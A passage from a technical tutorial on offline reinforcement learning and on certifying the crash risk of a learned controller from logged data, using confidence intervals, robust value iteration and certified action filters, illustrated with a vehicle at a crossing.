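Without completeness, errors can multiply from step to step. With two features, even if the logs cover both feature directions equally, a fitted error can grow by a factor of up to √2 per step because the next state may combine the errors in both features. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.001 can grow to about 1. With completeness, the function to be fitted at each step is always in F, so the errors only add up.

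Completeness is hard to ensure. Adding functions to F can only help realizability, but it can break completeness because the backups of the new functions may be outside F. A larger neural network can therefore make completeness less plausible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes all-policy coverage and Bellman completeness as strong assumptions that are usually made together, and notes that earlier work had relaxed only one at a time.

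*A Tutorial* lists which combinations of assumptions are enough for linear features. "Yes" means some algorithm succeeds with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of features, the horizon, the number of actions and 1/ε.

| What the features can represent | What the logs cover | Form of the logs | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of all policies | Every feature direction | Any | No |
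| Values of all policies | All policies | Any | No |
| Values of all policies | All policies | Whole episodes | Yes |
| Backups of all candidates (completeness) | All policies | Any | Yes |
| Transition probabilities and rewards | One good policy | Whole episodes | Yes |
| Values of one policy | One good policy | Whole episodes | No |

In the first case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon. The second and third cases differ only in the form of the logs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failure to "over-coverage", where the data include states that policies reach rarely or never. Records from these states are accurate, but they can hide the differences between systems that matter to a real controller. Whole episodes avoid part of this problem because the logging policy must have reached every state in them. Engineers should therefore store complete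 episodes rather than shuffled single transitions.

### Knowing the optimal values is not enough

These results had left open whether a realizable Q\*, Bellman completeness and good coverage of the optimal policy are enough together. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that they are not.

Their counterexample starts with a choice between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The action with the higher probability leads to a random state in a large group W_B, and the other leads to a random state in a large group W_A. Every state in W_B then leads to a final state s_B, and every state in W_A leads to a final state s_A. At s_B, an action z gives a reward of 1. At s_A, z gives no reward, and of two other actions, x and y, one gives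 a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 2. The logs contain only z in the final states.

The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z. The logs cover this policy well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2, and the learner has only four candidate functions to choose from. But the optimal value is 1 in both groups, because x or y does as well at s_A as z does at s_B, so the learner can't tell from the optimal values which first action leads to W_B, where the logged action z is good. A learner that can't determine this loses about 1/2 on average.

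The learner can decide between u and v in two ways. It can compare their rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or it can look for a state in the large groups that appears both as the outcome of u or v and as the start of another record. With single transitions, finding such a match takes about √S records. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, both methods need about a million records. When the logs contain whole episodes, a modified construction gives a lower bound proportional to the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², ignoring the dependence on the error and a polynomial factor in H. The amount of data needed is therefore exponential in the horizon H when the state space is large and Δ is small.

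Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible again. One is that the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best. Another is that the objective penalises departures from a fixed reference policy, in which case the loss shrinks as √(C/n) for n records. If the reference were the logging policy, the engineer would be looking for a controller that improves on the human driver while staying fairly close to what the driver did.

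### Which claim needs which coverage

A sound upper bound on risk is pessimism under another name. If an episode earns 1 for finishing safely and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 1 minus the risk, so a lower bound on the reward is an upper bound on the risk. Ni and colleagues write the pessimistic objective as

max_π min_m J(π, m),

where m ranges over all models consistent with the data. For a given controller, the inner minimum is already its certificate, and only the search for a controller needs the outer maximum. If the set of models contains the true system, the certificate is valid no matter how poor the coverage is. With no data at all, it simply says that the risk is at most 100%. Coverage determines whether the certificate is small enough to be useful.

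| Claim | Pairs that need data | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| This controller's risk is at most x | Those that this controller visits | "go" and "brake" for the new controller |
| Some controller has a risk of at most x | Those of one good controller | "wait" |
| No controller has a risk above x | Every reachable pair | All four pairs |
| No controller is safer than this one | Every reachable pair, unless other knowledge rules some out | All four pairs |

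The last row is consistent with the theorem on single-policy coverage, which guarantees a nearly optimal controller when the logs cover an optimal one. The engineer can't confirm that condition from the logs if they lack a pair that might be better. At the crossing, for example, the driver never swerved, but swerving might be perfectly safe, and the safest controller might be one that swerves.

Partial logs can support a claim about every controller if the engineer blocks the actions the logs don't cover, because the claim then applies only to controllers that can still run. If the vehicle can't swerve, for example, three well-covered pairs are enough. Baheri and Wei blocked uncovered actions in their simulated file system.

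The order of the maximum and minimum matters, as Liu and colleagues show with two actions, x and y, and two models that both fit the data. In the first model, x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of 0. In the second, x has a reward of 0.49 and y has a reward of 0.51. The worst case is 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so x is the cautious choice. Some methods choose the model with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and then take its best action, y. An engineer who also verified y against that model would get a value of 0.51, when the true value could be 0. Fixing the controller first and then finding the worst model for that controller avoids this error.

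Pessimistic methods can also reject good controllers. In the two-option test by Ni and colleagues, a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the logged option, even when the other is much better. Their alternative averages over plausible models and tries the unlogged option after deployment, which loses a little if that option is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, the resulting algorithm did about as well as the leading pessimistic ones, so pessimism isn't necessary for good average performance. At the crossing, however, trying the unlogged option means swerving in front of another vehicle.

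## Turning logged counts into confidence sets for transition probabilities

To find the worst model that fits the logs, the engineer first has to find, for each row, the transition probabilities that could plausibly have produced the counts. In a typical set of logs from the crossing, 20 of the 200 "go" records led to "near", and none of the 20 "brake" records led to a crash. The engineer wants upper limits on both probabilities that hold at once with 95% confidence, so each limit may be wrong with a probability α of 2.5%.

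### From a count to an upper limit

Suppose an outcome occurred k times in n visits, so that its frequency is p̂ = k/n. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. It gives the upper limit

p̂ + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

The penalties in the pessimistic algorithm were Hoeffding margins. For "go" the margin is 0.096 and the limit is 0.196. For "brake" the limit is 0.304. The margin depends on n and α but not on p̂, so it has to be wide enough for an outcome that occurs half the time. This makes it wider than necessary for rare outcomes, whose frequencies vary much less between datasets.

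The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer occurrences in n visits have probability α. For "brake" this means solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.168. For "go" the engineer needs software to compute the limit, 0.150, as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

Tools differ in how they handle a count of zero. The lower limit is 0, and the upper limit still follows from the formula. Kueffner and colleagues instead set the interval to 0 to 1, which is valid but ignores the 20 safe brakings. Crash counts are usually zero, so the engineer should check how the software handles this case.

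### Limits on a whole row

A row can have many possible next states, and an engineer may prefer one statement about all of them. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Half of it equals the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any group of next states. A row with m possible next states has 2ᵐ − 2 such groups, leaving out the empty group and the full one. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every group and adding up the error probabilities gives a bound due to Weissman and colleagues:

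Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ η ) ≤ (2ᵐ − 2) · exp(−nη²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for η gives the radius of the confidence set, √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2)/α) ). The set contains every distribution within that distance of the observed frequencies, so the crash probability in any of them exceeds its observed frequency by at most half the radius.

The table compares the methods at the crossing, where the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. It also includes the textbook normal interval, which adds 1.96 estimated standard errors to the frequency.

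| Method | Limit on "near" after "go" (20 of 200) | Limit on a crash after "brake" (0 of 20) | Valid for every true probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.150 | 0.168 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.196 | 0.304 | Yes |
| Weissman, two possible next states | 0.205 | 0.331 | Yes |
| Weissman, all four states possible | 0.226 | 0.398 | Yes |
| Textbook normal interval | 0.142 | 0 | No |

Meggendorfer and colleagues show that the Weissman bound is the same as a two-sided Hoeffding interval when there are two possible next states. As the number of next states m increases, the bound's radius grows roughly as √m, and it can become much looser than separate intervals for each state. Suppose a row has 50 possible next states, one of them a crash, and the logs contain 10,000 visits without a crash. The Weissman set allows a crash probability of up to 0.044. If the engineer instead gives each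 next state its own Clopper-Pearson limit and a fiftieth of the allowed error probability, the limit on a crash is 0.0008. Separate limits do worse when many of the next states are bad, because they allow the probabilities of all those states to be underestimated at once, while the L1 distance caps the total underestimate.

The textbook interval gives a limit of zero after 20 brakings because the estimated standard error of a zero count is zero. This repeats the plug-in model's error, but with a stated confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that such intervals reach their stated confidence only on average over all possible values of p. They surveyed tools for statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from random runs. Five of eight tools used a valid method by default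 when the number of runs was set in advance, but only two of ten did when the user set a precision instead.

Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend either Clopper-Pearson or a corrected Wilson score interval. Budde and colleagues report that the corrected Wilson interval can fall short of its stated confidence when the confidence level is high and p is close to 0 or 1. Crash probabilities are close to 0, so Clopper-Pearson is the better choice here.

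### Splitting the error over rows

A certificate usually relies on many rows. The probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so an engineer can keep the total at or below δ by allowing each of R rows a failure probability of δ/R. The total δ is often called the confidence budget. At the crossing, splitting 5% over two rows gives the 2.5% used above. If 1,000 rows shared the 5%, each row's share would be 500 times smaller, but the limit for "brake" would rise only from 0.168 to 0.39.

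Splitting the budget over two rows is valid only if the engineer chose the controller before looking at the logs. Otherwise, every row that a candidate controller might use needs a share. With four rows, the limit for "brake" is 0.197. In return, the engineer can use the same logs to search for a controller and certify it. Baheri and Wei prove this from the fact that the choice of controller doesn't affect whether the sets contain the true rows.

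The engineer can also divide the error budget among fewer intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that a row with one possible next state needs no interval, and a row with two needs only one, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If a state can be entered in only one way, the engineer can merge the step into it with the step out of it and estimate their combined probability. At the crossing, this means counting crashes per "go" episode instead of estimating the "go" and "brake" rows separately.

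### How much the better intervals save

Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. Meggendorfer and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they computed how many samples it would take to learn every transition probability in a set of standard verification models, with a total error of 10%. Clopper-Pearson reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average, and by between 1.20 and 1.44 in individual cases.

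The two results are consistent because the advantage shrinks as each interval's share of the error budget gets smaller, and in large models each transition gets a tiny share. For high precision, the ratio of sample sizes is close to 2 ln(2/α)/z², where α is the error allowed for a two-sided interval and z is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. The ratio is about 1.9 for α = 0.05, 1.4 for α = 0.001 and 1.2 for α = 10⁻⁶.

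Both comparisons are for the worst case, an outcome that occurs half the time. The gain is much larger for rare outcomes. To show that a crash has a probability below 0.01 when the logs contain no crashes, with α = 2.5%, the engineer needs 18,445 brakings with Hoeffding and 368 with Clopper-Pearson.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also tested their improvements together, including the savings in budget, on nine reachability questions. They matched the older method's precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples, and with more than 10 times fewer in six of the nine cases. Much of this reduction probably came from the structural savings, since the better intervals alone had saved much less.

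### When the number of visits depends on the outcomes

All these limits assume that n does not depend on the outcomes. In logs that nobody designed, n is not fixed in advance. This does no harm at the crossing, because the vehicle visits each row at most once per episode and the driver decides to go before finding out what happens. The number of brakings depends on how often "go" led to "near", but not on how the brakings ended. Given that there were 20 brakings, their outcomes are still 20 independent draws. This assumes that the driver behaves the same way throughout. If the driver stops going after a crash, the number of "go" records depends on earlier outcomes.

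Loops remove this protection. Suppose that waiting can leave the vehicle in "approach", where the driver has to choose again. If the driver keeps waiting, each failure adds another visit to the row, and the first success ends the visits. A log of one such episode therefore always contains zero or more failures followed by one success. If waiting succeeds half the time, the observed success frequency averages about 0.69 over many such logs, rather than 0.5.

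Confidence limits can also fail when earlier results decide how much data is collected. Suppose an operator tries a machine setting 20 times, then tries it 20 more times only if something went wrong. If the true failure probability is 0.17, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with α = 2.5% is below the true value in about 4.1% of such logs. More opportunities to stop make the error more frequent. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if someone recomputes a standard interval after every record, with a small enough α, the interval will at some point exclude the true value with probability one. This happens because a running average strays from its expected value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often.

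One remedy is to fix a number of records n₀ for each row before looking at the logs. Baheri and Wei use exactly the first n₀ records of a row and discard the rest. The limits then hold because whether a visit is among the first n₀ is determined before its outcome is known. A row with fewer than n₀ records counts as unvisited, which makes the certificate looser but keeps it valid. At the crossing, about 47% of datasets would have too few brakings if n₀ were 20. Only 2% would if n₀ were 12, but the upper limit on the crash probability would then be 0.265 with no recorded crashes. Discarding data can make the filter more restrictive. In Baheri and Wei's grid experiment, it blocked 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used every record.

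An engineer who has already seen the counts can no longer fix n₀ honestly, but can split the logged episodes into two sets, using the counts in one to choose n₀ for each row and taking the records from the other. Baheri and Wei similarly recommend separating the logs used to design the states from those used for certification. At the crossing, an equal split would leave about 10 brakings and a limit of at least 0.31.

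The third remedy is a confidence sequence, an interval that is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. One version that Kueffner and colleagues describe computes a score for each candidate crash probability p. Before each record, a rule uses the earlier records to predict a crash with probability (crashes + 1)/(visits + 2). The score of p is the probability that these predictions gave to the whole log, divided by the log's probability under p. If p is the true value, the probability that its score ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%, however long the log grows. The engineer can therefore exclude every p whose score has reached 40.

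After 20 brakings without a crash, the predicted probabilities of the outcomes multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 20/21 = 1/21. The score exceeds 40 when (1 − p)²⁰ is below 1/840, so the limit is 0.286. For "go" the limit is 0.194. This interval uses every record and needs no advance planning, but its limits are clearly higher than 0.168 and 0.150. The crossing has no loops, so the engineer can keep the narrower intervals.

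### Transitions the logs have never recorded

A transition with probability p is missing from n records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is above zero for any p below 1. A longer log lowers the upper confidence limit on an unseen transition but never brings it to zero. After 10 million brakings without a crash, the Clopper-Pearson limit would be about 0.0000004. Even a probability that small can matter in a system that runs indefinitely, as in the example of the coin tossed forever, so the engineer needs either a list of possible next states or a minimum transition probability.

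Baheri and Wei note that adding states to the list of possible next states is always safe because it can only widen the confidence set, but leaving out a real next state breaks the guarantee. Without a list, the engineer knows only that "clear" has a probability of at least 0.832 after "brake" and must treat the remaining 0.168 as a possible crash.

With a known minimum p_min, the engineer usually computes a lower limit for the probability of each next state in the logs. Once these limits add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left, so no other next state is possible. With p_min = 0.002 and an error of 5%, a "brake" row in which every record led to "clear" needs 1,497 visits, the number given earlier. The "go" row needs about 350,000, because its separate lower limits for "near" and "clear" must also allow for uncertainty about how the probability divides between them.

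A direct argument requires far fewer visits for "go". At most 500 next states can have a probability of 0.002 or more, and the chance that any given one is still unseen after n visits is at most 0.998ⁿ. After about 4,600 visits, these chances sum to less than 5%, so the chance of having missed any such state is also below 5%.

Kueffner and colleagues consider a minimum probability reasonable in chemistry, where bounds on reaction rates are typically known. A minimum is hard to defend for crashes, and if it were one in a million, even the "brake" row would need about 3 million visits. A list is therefore more practical for driving.

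"Swerve" has no records, so its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0 to 1, and its confidence set has to contain every distribution over the listed next states, including one in which a crash is certain. Any smaller set would exclude a distribution that is just as consistent with the logs as the ones it contains.

Under this rule, an unvisited row matters only if its list includes a next state from which harm is possible. In Baheri and Wei's file system, the rule removed 4.2% of the pairs, whereas blocking every pair with fewer than 10 records would have removed 80.2%. At the crossing, "crash" is on the list for "swerve", and a single safe swerve would lower the upper limit on the probability of a crash only from 1 to 0.975.

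## Bounding the new controller's probability of reaching a bad state

The confidence sets limit the error in each row, but the engineer needs a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state during a whole episode. An episode passes through several rows, and an error in one row also affects the estimate of how often the controller reaches the others.

### How row errors add up along a path

Fix a controller, and let P(s′ | s) be the true probability of moving from s to s′ under it, averaged over the actions it might take. Let Vₖ(s) be the true probability of entering a bad state within k steps, and V̂ₖ(s) the same probability in the estimated model. Both equal 1 in a bad state, which counts as permanent once the system has entered it. For every other state, adding and subtracting the same term splits the error in two:

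Vₖ(s) − V̂ₖ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) [Vₖ₋₁(s′) − V̂ₖ₋₁(s′)] + Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂ₖ₋₁(s′)

The first sum is an average of the errors for the remaining k − 1 steps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum is the new error from this step. If the L1 distance between the true and estimated rows is at most β, the two rows differ by moving at most β/2 of probability from some next states to others. Each unit moved changes the sum by at most 1, because V̂ lies between 0 and 1. A step therefore adds at most β/2, and over T steps

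|V_T(s) − V̂_T(s)| ≤ Tβ/2.

With β = 0.01 in every row, a 100-step risk could be wrong by 0.5. Over 1,000 steps the formula gives 5, which is useless for a probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this defect by tracking how much two distributions have in common, meaning the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − β/2 of this overlap, so at least (1 − β/2)ᵀ of it is left after T steps. Since bad states are permanent, the probability of a crash by step T is the probability of being in a bad state at step T, and the two models can disagree about it by at most

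1 − (1 − β/2)ᵀ.

The error bound is 0.39 for 100 steps and 0.993 for 1,000. No tighter bound is possible knowing only β, because the error equals the bound when a vehicle stays in one state where the estimated crash probability is zero and the true one is β/2 per step.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas, after a lemma that Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that explores an unknown system while building a partial model of it. The lemma assumes that every transition probability in the model is within α of the true one. The proof sets aside the paths that use a very unlikely transition, which together have little probability, and shows that on all other paths the relative errors stay small when multiplied over T steps. For the T-step return to be within ε of the true one, α must be of the order of (ε/(NTG))²,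 where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return, which is 1 for a crash probability. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and ε = 0.01, α must be about 10⁻¹⁴, whereas the argument by rows allows an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per transition.

The lemma is usually stated for total reward, where the bound grows quadratically with the number of steps H. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, a wrong transition early in the episode affects all the later rewards, and the classical bound is βH(H − 1)/4. A crash happens at most once, so the bound for a reachability probability grows only linearly in H.

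All these formulas apply the error bound of the model's worst row at every step. Applying the split above repeatedly instead gives the error as a sum of one-step errors along the controller's path through the true system. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses this form. Each row in the sum is weighted by how often the controller visits it, so rows it never visits contribute nothing. At the crossing, the Weissman radius for "brake" is 0.66, so the uniform formula bounds the new controller's two-step risk at 66%. The plug-in model's actual error is 0.1 percentage points, which is the probability of reaching "near" times the crash probability the model misses there.

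### Interval MDPs and one backup by hand

The exact sum depends on the true probabilities, which the engineer doesn't know, but a computer can search the confidence sets for the probabilities that make the controller's risk as high as possible. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. In verification tools, the search is commonly treated as a game in which an imaginary opponent, often called nature or the adversary, picks the probabilities within those limits. Once the controller's and the opponent's choices are fixed, the result is an ordinary Markov chain.

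*Robust value iteration* computes the worst case backwards from the end of the episode. The bound V̄ is 1 in bad states, and for every other state it starts at 0. Each round then replaces it by

V̄ₖ(s) = max over all allowed rows q of Σₛ′ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

For an interval MDP, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a simple method for finding the best or worst row of transition probabilities. To get an upper bound on risk, the method sorts the next states from most to least dangerous and assigns each its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability in that order, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next.

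At the crossing, the sorted list is short. After "brake", a crash has value 1 and an upper limit of 0.168, and "clear" has value 0. The worst row puts 0.168 on the crash, so V̄(near) = 0.168. After "go", the worst row puts 0.150 on "near" and the rest on "clear", so

V̄(approach) = 0.150 × 0.168 + 0.850 × 0 = 0.025.

The new controller's risk is certified to be at most about 2.5%, with 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, provided that the system has not changed and the list of next states is complete. The true risk is 0.1%, and the plug-in estimate is zero.

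With three possible next states, the lower limits start to matter. Suppose the engineer also lists "stalled" as a possible result of going. The logs contain no stalls, so nothing limits what happens after one, and its value is 1. With rounded limits, the backup for "go" looks like this:

| Next state | Limits | V̄ | Lower limit first | Share of the remaining 0.10 | Worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
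| stalled | 0 to 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| near | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.168 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| clear | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

The new bound is 0.02 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.168, or about 4.4%. The probability of "near" is 0.14 rather than its upper limit of 0.15 because "clear" must have a probability of at least 0.84. The 0.02 term, almost half of the bound, comes from an event that has never happened in the logs.

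For an L1 confidence set the computation is similar. It starts from the observed frequencies and moves up to β/2 of probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous one. The choice of method makes a large difference to the result for the new controller, even though every method in this table allows a total error probability of 5%:

| Method | Upper bound on the new controller's risk |
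|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate plus Tβ/2 | 66% |
| Penalties added at every pair (four pairs) | 15% |
| Robust value iteration, Weissman sets | 6.8% |
| Robust value iteration, Clopper-Pearson intervals | 2.5% |
| One interval for crashes per "go" episode | 1.5% |

The penalties include the full uncertainty about "go", as if a misplaced outcome could mean a certain crash. Robust value iteration weights that uncertainty by the difference in danger between "near" and "clear". The bound in the last row is lower still because it needs one limit instead of two, while the two-row method assumes that both estimates are at their worst at once. A single count works here only because the logging driver also braked after every close encounter. With separate rows, the engineer can recombine the data for a controller that behaves differently from the driver.

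None of these bounds is low enough to justify replacing the human driver, whose risk is 0.2%. With 1,000 brakings and the expected ten crashes, the two-row certificate would fall just below 0.2%. If the driver kept choosing to go at the same rate, collecting that many brakings would take about 500,000 logged episodes, fifty times the present number.

Robust value iteration can handle problems much too large to calculate by hand. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm, two widely used verification programs, implement it. The method adds some pessimism in systems with loops because it picks the worst probabilities for a row anew at every step. A row's probabilities may therefore change between visits within one episode, unlike in the true system. The bound remains valid because the choices include using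 the same probabilities on every visit.

### Why "ever" is harder than "within T steps"

Suppose that a waiting vehicle is still waiting one second later with probability 0.998, is hit by another car with probability 0.001, and finds the road clear with probability 0.001. The last two outcomes are equally likely, so the vehicle eventually crashes with probability 1/2. Raising the crash probability to 0.002 and lowering the clearing probability to 0 would make an eventual crash certain, and the reverse change would make it impossible. Each change moves the transition probabilities by only 0.002 in L1 distance. An error of this size can change the risk over ten seconds by at most 0.01, but over an unlimited time it can change the risk to any value from 0 to 1.

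*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a general version for linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of states. A learner can get a PAC guarantee for a requirement if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the requirement is met.

Bounding the risk is much easier when the engineer knows the graph, meaning which transitions are possible. If no sequence of possible transitions leads from a state to a crash, the risk of crashing from that state is exactly 0 over any length of time, however badly the engineer has estimated the probabilities. The value iteration method in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore first finds the states from which success is certain and those from which it is impossible. It fixes their values at 1 and 0 and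 iterates only over the rest.

When waiting can end in either a crash or a clearing, the engineer needs an upper limit on the crash probability per second and a lower limit on the clearing probability. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 seconds of waiting with one crash and one clearing. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the crash probability is 0.0056 per second, but the lower limit on the clearing probability is only 0.000025, so the upper bound on the probability of ever crashing is 99.5%. With 100,000 seconds and 100 endings of each kind, the bound falls to 60%. Using only the 200 endings to estimate the probability that a wait ends in a crash lowers the bound to about 57%, but this requires knowing that the waiting eventually ends.

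Even with exact intervals, value iteration can stop too early. Starting from below, it gives the waiting vehicle a risk of 0.001 after one round and about 0.002 after two. A program that stops when a round changes the result by less than 0.001 would report 0.002, although the true risk is 0.5. More rounds would help, but the engineer wouldn't know by how much. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives a worst-case limit from the fact that at least p_min^S of the probability reaches an end state in every S steps, where S is the number of states. With ten states and p_min = 0.1, that fraction is one in ten billion, and the resulting limit is far too large to use.

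Verification tools have two better options. One adds a second value that starts at 1 and comes down, so that the true probability always lies between the two. This can get stuck when the controller is able to remain in a group of states forever, because staying gives the group the value it already has, so an upper value of 1 never falls. Ashok and colleagues fix this by reducing the group's upper values to the value of its best exit. The other option, optimistic value iteration, iterates from below until the result seems to have settled, then guesses a slightly higher number and tests it with another backup. For the waiting vehicle, a guess of 0.51 gives 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.51 = 0.50998. The backup did not raise the guess, so further iteration from below can never exceed it, and 0.51 is a valid upper bound. A guess of 0.49 fails the test because the backup raises it to 0.49002.

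### Choosing the controller from the same data

The derivations so far assumed a fixed controller. Usually an optimiser chooses the controller using the learned model, so it favours actions whose crashes happen to be missing from the logs. Lobel and Parr find that the policy that is optimal in the learned model can be worse than the truly optimal one by up to twice the maximum error for a fixed policy, because the model may underestimate the best policy's performance and overestimate the chosen one's. For the probability of a crash within T steps, the bound on this loss is Tβ instead of Tβ/2.

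Choosing a candidate by its recorded results also invalidates statistical guarantees that would hold for any single candidate. Suppose there are 20 possible manoeuvres in "near", each with 20 records and a true crash probability of 15%. A manoeuvre with no recorded crashes has a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 13.9%, which is too low. This happens to any given manoeuvre in only 3.9% of datasets, within the 5% error rate the limit allows. But at least one of the 20 manoeuvres has no recorded crashes in 55% of datasets. In all of these, an engineer who picks the manoeuvre with the fewest crashes and reports its ordinary limit will certify a false bound.

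The engineer can avoid this by making the limits hold for all 20 manoeuvres at once. Each then gets an error probability of 0.25%, and a clean record gives a limit of 26%, which is above the true value. Making the limits hold for every row of the model in the same way lets the engineer search for a controller and certify it with the same logs. This widens the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on the number of rows only through its logarithm. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 rows, and ln 4,000 ≈ 8.3. Covering its 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic controllers one by one would instead require ln(4¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 1,386.

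Control engineers often use a test set instead, designing the controller on one part of the data and counting its failures on the other. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large test set leads to a worse design, while a small one gives a looser guarantee. Its method uses all the data both to design the controller and to guarantee its performance. The method designs a controller from a small subset, adds the data point on which that controller does worst, and repeats. The fewer points it has to add, the stronger the guarantee.

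In the work by Paccagnan and colleagues, a data point can be a recorded disturbance, such as a sequence of gusts, whose distribution doesn't depend on the controller. An engineer can replay the same gusts against any controller. Logged decisions are harder to use, because a record of the human driver braking doesn't show what would have happened if the vehicle had swerved. A held-out set of logged episodes therefore can't test a controller that swerves. It can only provide fresh counts for the rows that the driver used.

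### A filter certified for every permitted controller

Baheri and Wei put these pieces together for software agents whose controller changes every few months. They certify a filter that blocks certain actions in certain states, and the bound applies to any controller running behind it. Besides controller-independence, their theorem assumes:

- that the next state depends only on the current state and action;
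- that harm is permanent, so an unsafe state can't be left;
- that the controller can always halt, which ends the episode safely;
- that the engineer's list of possible next states omits none.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the true probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most V̄ for every starting state, every number of steps up to T and every controller that takes only permitted actions. V̄ comes from the same robust backup as before, with an additional maximum over the permitted actions. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If V̄ₖ₋₁ bounds the risk for k − 1 steps, then the true k-step risk of any permitted action is at most the average of V̄ₖ₋₁ under the true row. This is at most the maximum average over the confidence set, because the set contains the true row. The bound also covers controllers that randomise or remember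 the whole history, since at each step they still choose a permitted action or a random mix of permitted actions.

At the crossing, permitting every action would give a bound of about 16%, since the worst controller goes and then swerves, and swerving may always cause a crash. Blocking "swerve" lowers the bound to about 3% for all remaining controllers. But a car in the middle of a crossing has no safe way to halt, so the third assumption, which is mild for software, would need a separate argument for a car.

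Baheri and Wei decide what to block by starting with every action permitted and removing one at a time until the certificate meets a chosen risk limit. They favor removals that reduce the risk a lot and would hardly affect a task-oriented controller. The search always ends successfully, because a filter that permits only halting has a risk of zero.

They first tested the method on a 7 by 7 grid with known probabilities. The central 3 by 3 block was unsafe, start and goal were in opposite corners, and moves slipped with probability 0.16. An episode lasted at most 16 steps. Without a filter, the worst controller reached the unsafe block almost every time. From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10, the method produced a filter and certified a worst-case risk of at most 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009. Over 40,000 simulated episodes, the worst controller the filter permitted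 reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of them, and a competent controller and a random one almost never did.

The simple formula would have given no useful bound on this grid, because the radius of each row's confidence set is about 0.15 or more, which puts Tβ/2 above 1. Robust value iteration gives a usable bound because the filter blocks most dangerous moves, and errors in rows far from the unsafe block hardly affect the risk.

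Baheri and Wei then drew 100 new datasets for each of two log sizes and built a filter from each dataset.

| Logged episodes | Datasets in which the certificate held | Average certificate | Average exact worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

A hundred successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, so the result supports the promised 95%. The average certificate barely changes with more data because the search stops as soon as the certificate is below 0.10. Instead, the filters blocked fewer actions as the data grew, and the true risk rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. For one fixed filter, the certificate did shrink, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. In theory, the certificate exceeds the exact risk by at most Tβ when all relevant rows have enough records, and the excess should fall at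 least as fast as 1/√M for M episodes. The measured excess fell somewhat faster. However, coverage was nearly complete even with 2,500 episodes, when only 1.5 of 200 rows on average had too few records, so the grid tests the statistics much more than it tests missing data.

The assumption about states deserves more caution. If the true rows can vary with the earlier history by an L1 distance of up to η, the certificate has to rise by as much as Tη/2. With 16 steps, even η = 0.01 can add 0.08, which is more than the certificate itself (0.072). On the grid, where there was no such dependence, random variation alone produced an apparent distance of 0.14, so the logs could not have confirmed an η small enough to keep the certificate useful.

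Baheri and Wei used the simulated file system, whose logs contained no hazards, to study missing data. They built five filters from these logs, including the plug-in filter and the one based on confidence sets. A competent agent did equally well behind all five, so Baheri and Wei could tell which filters were safe only from the worst controller each one permitted.

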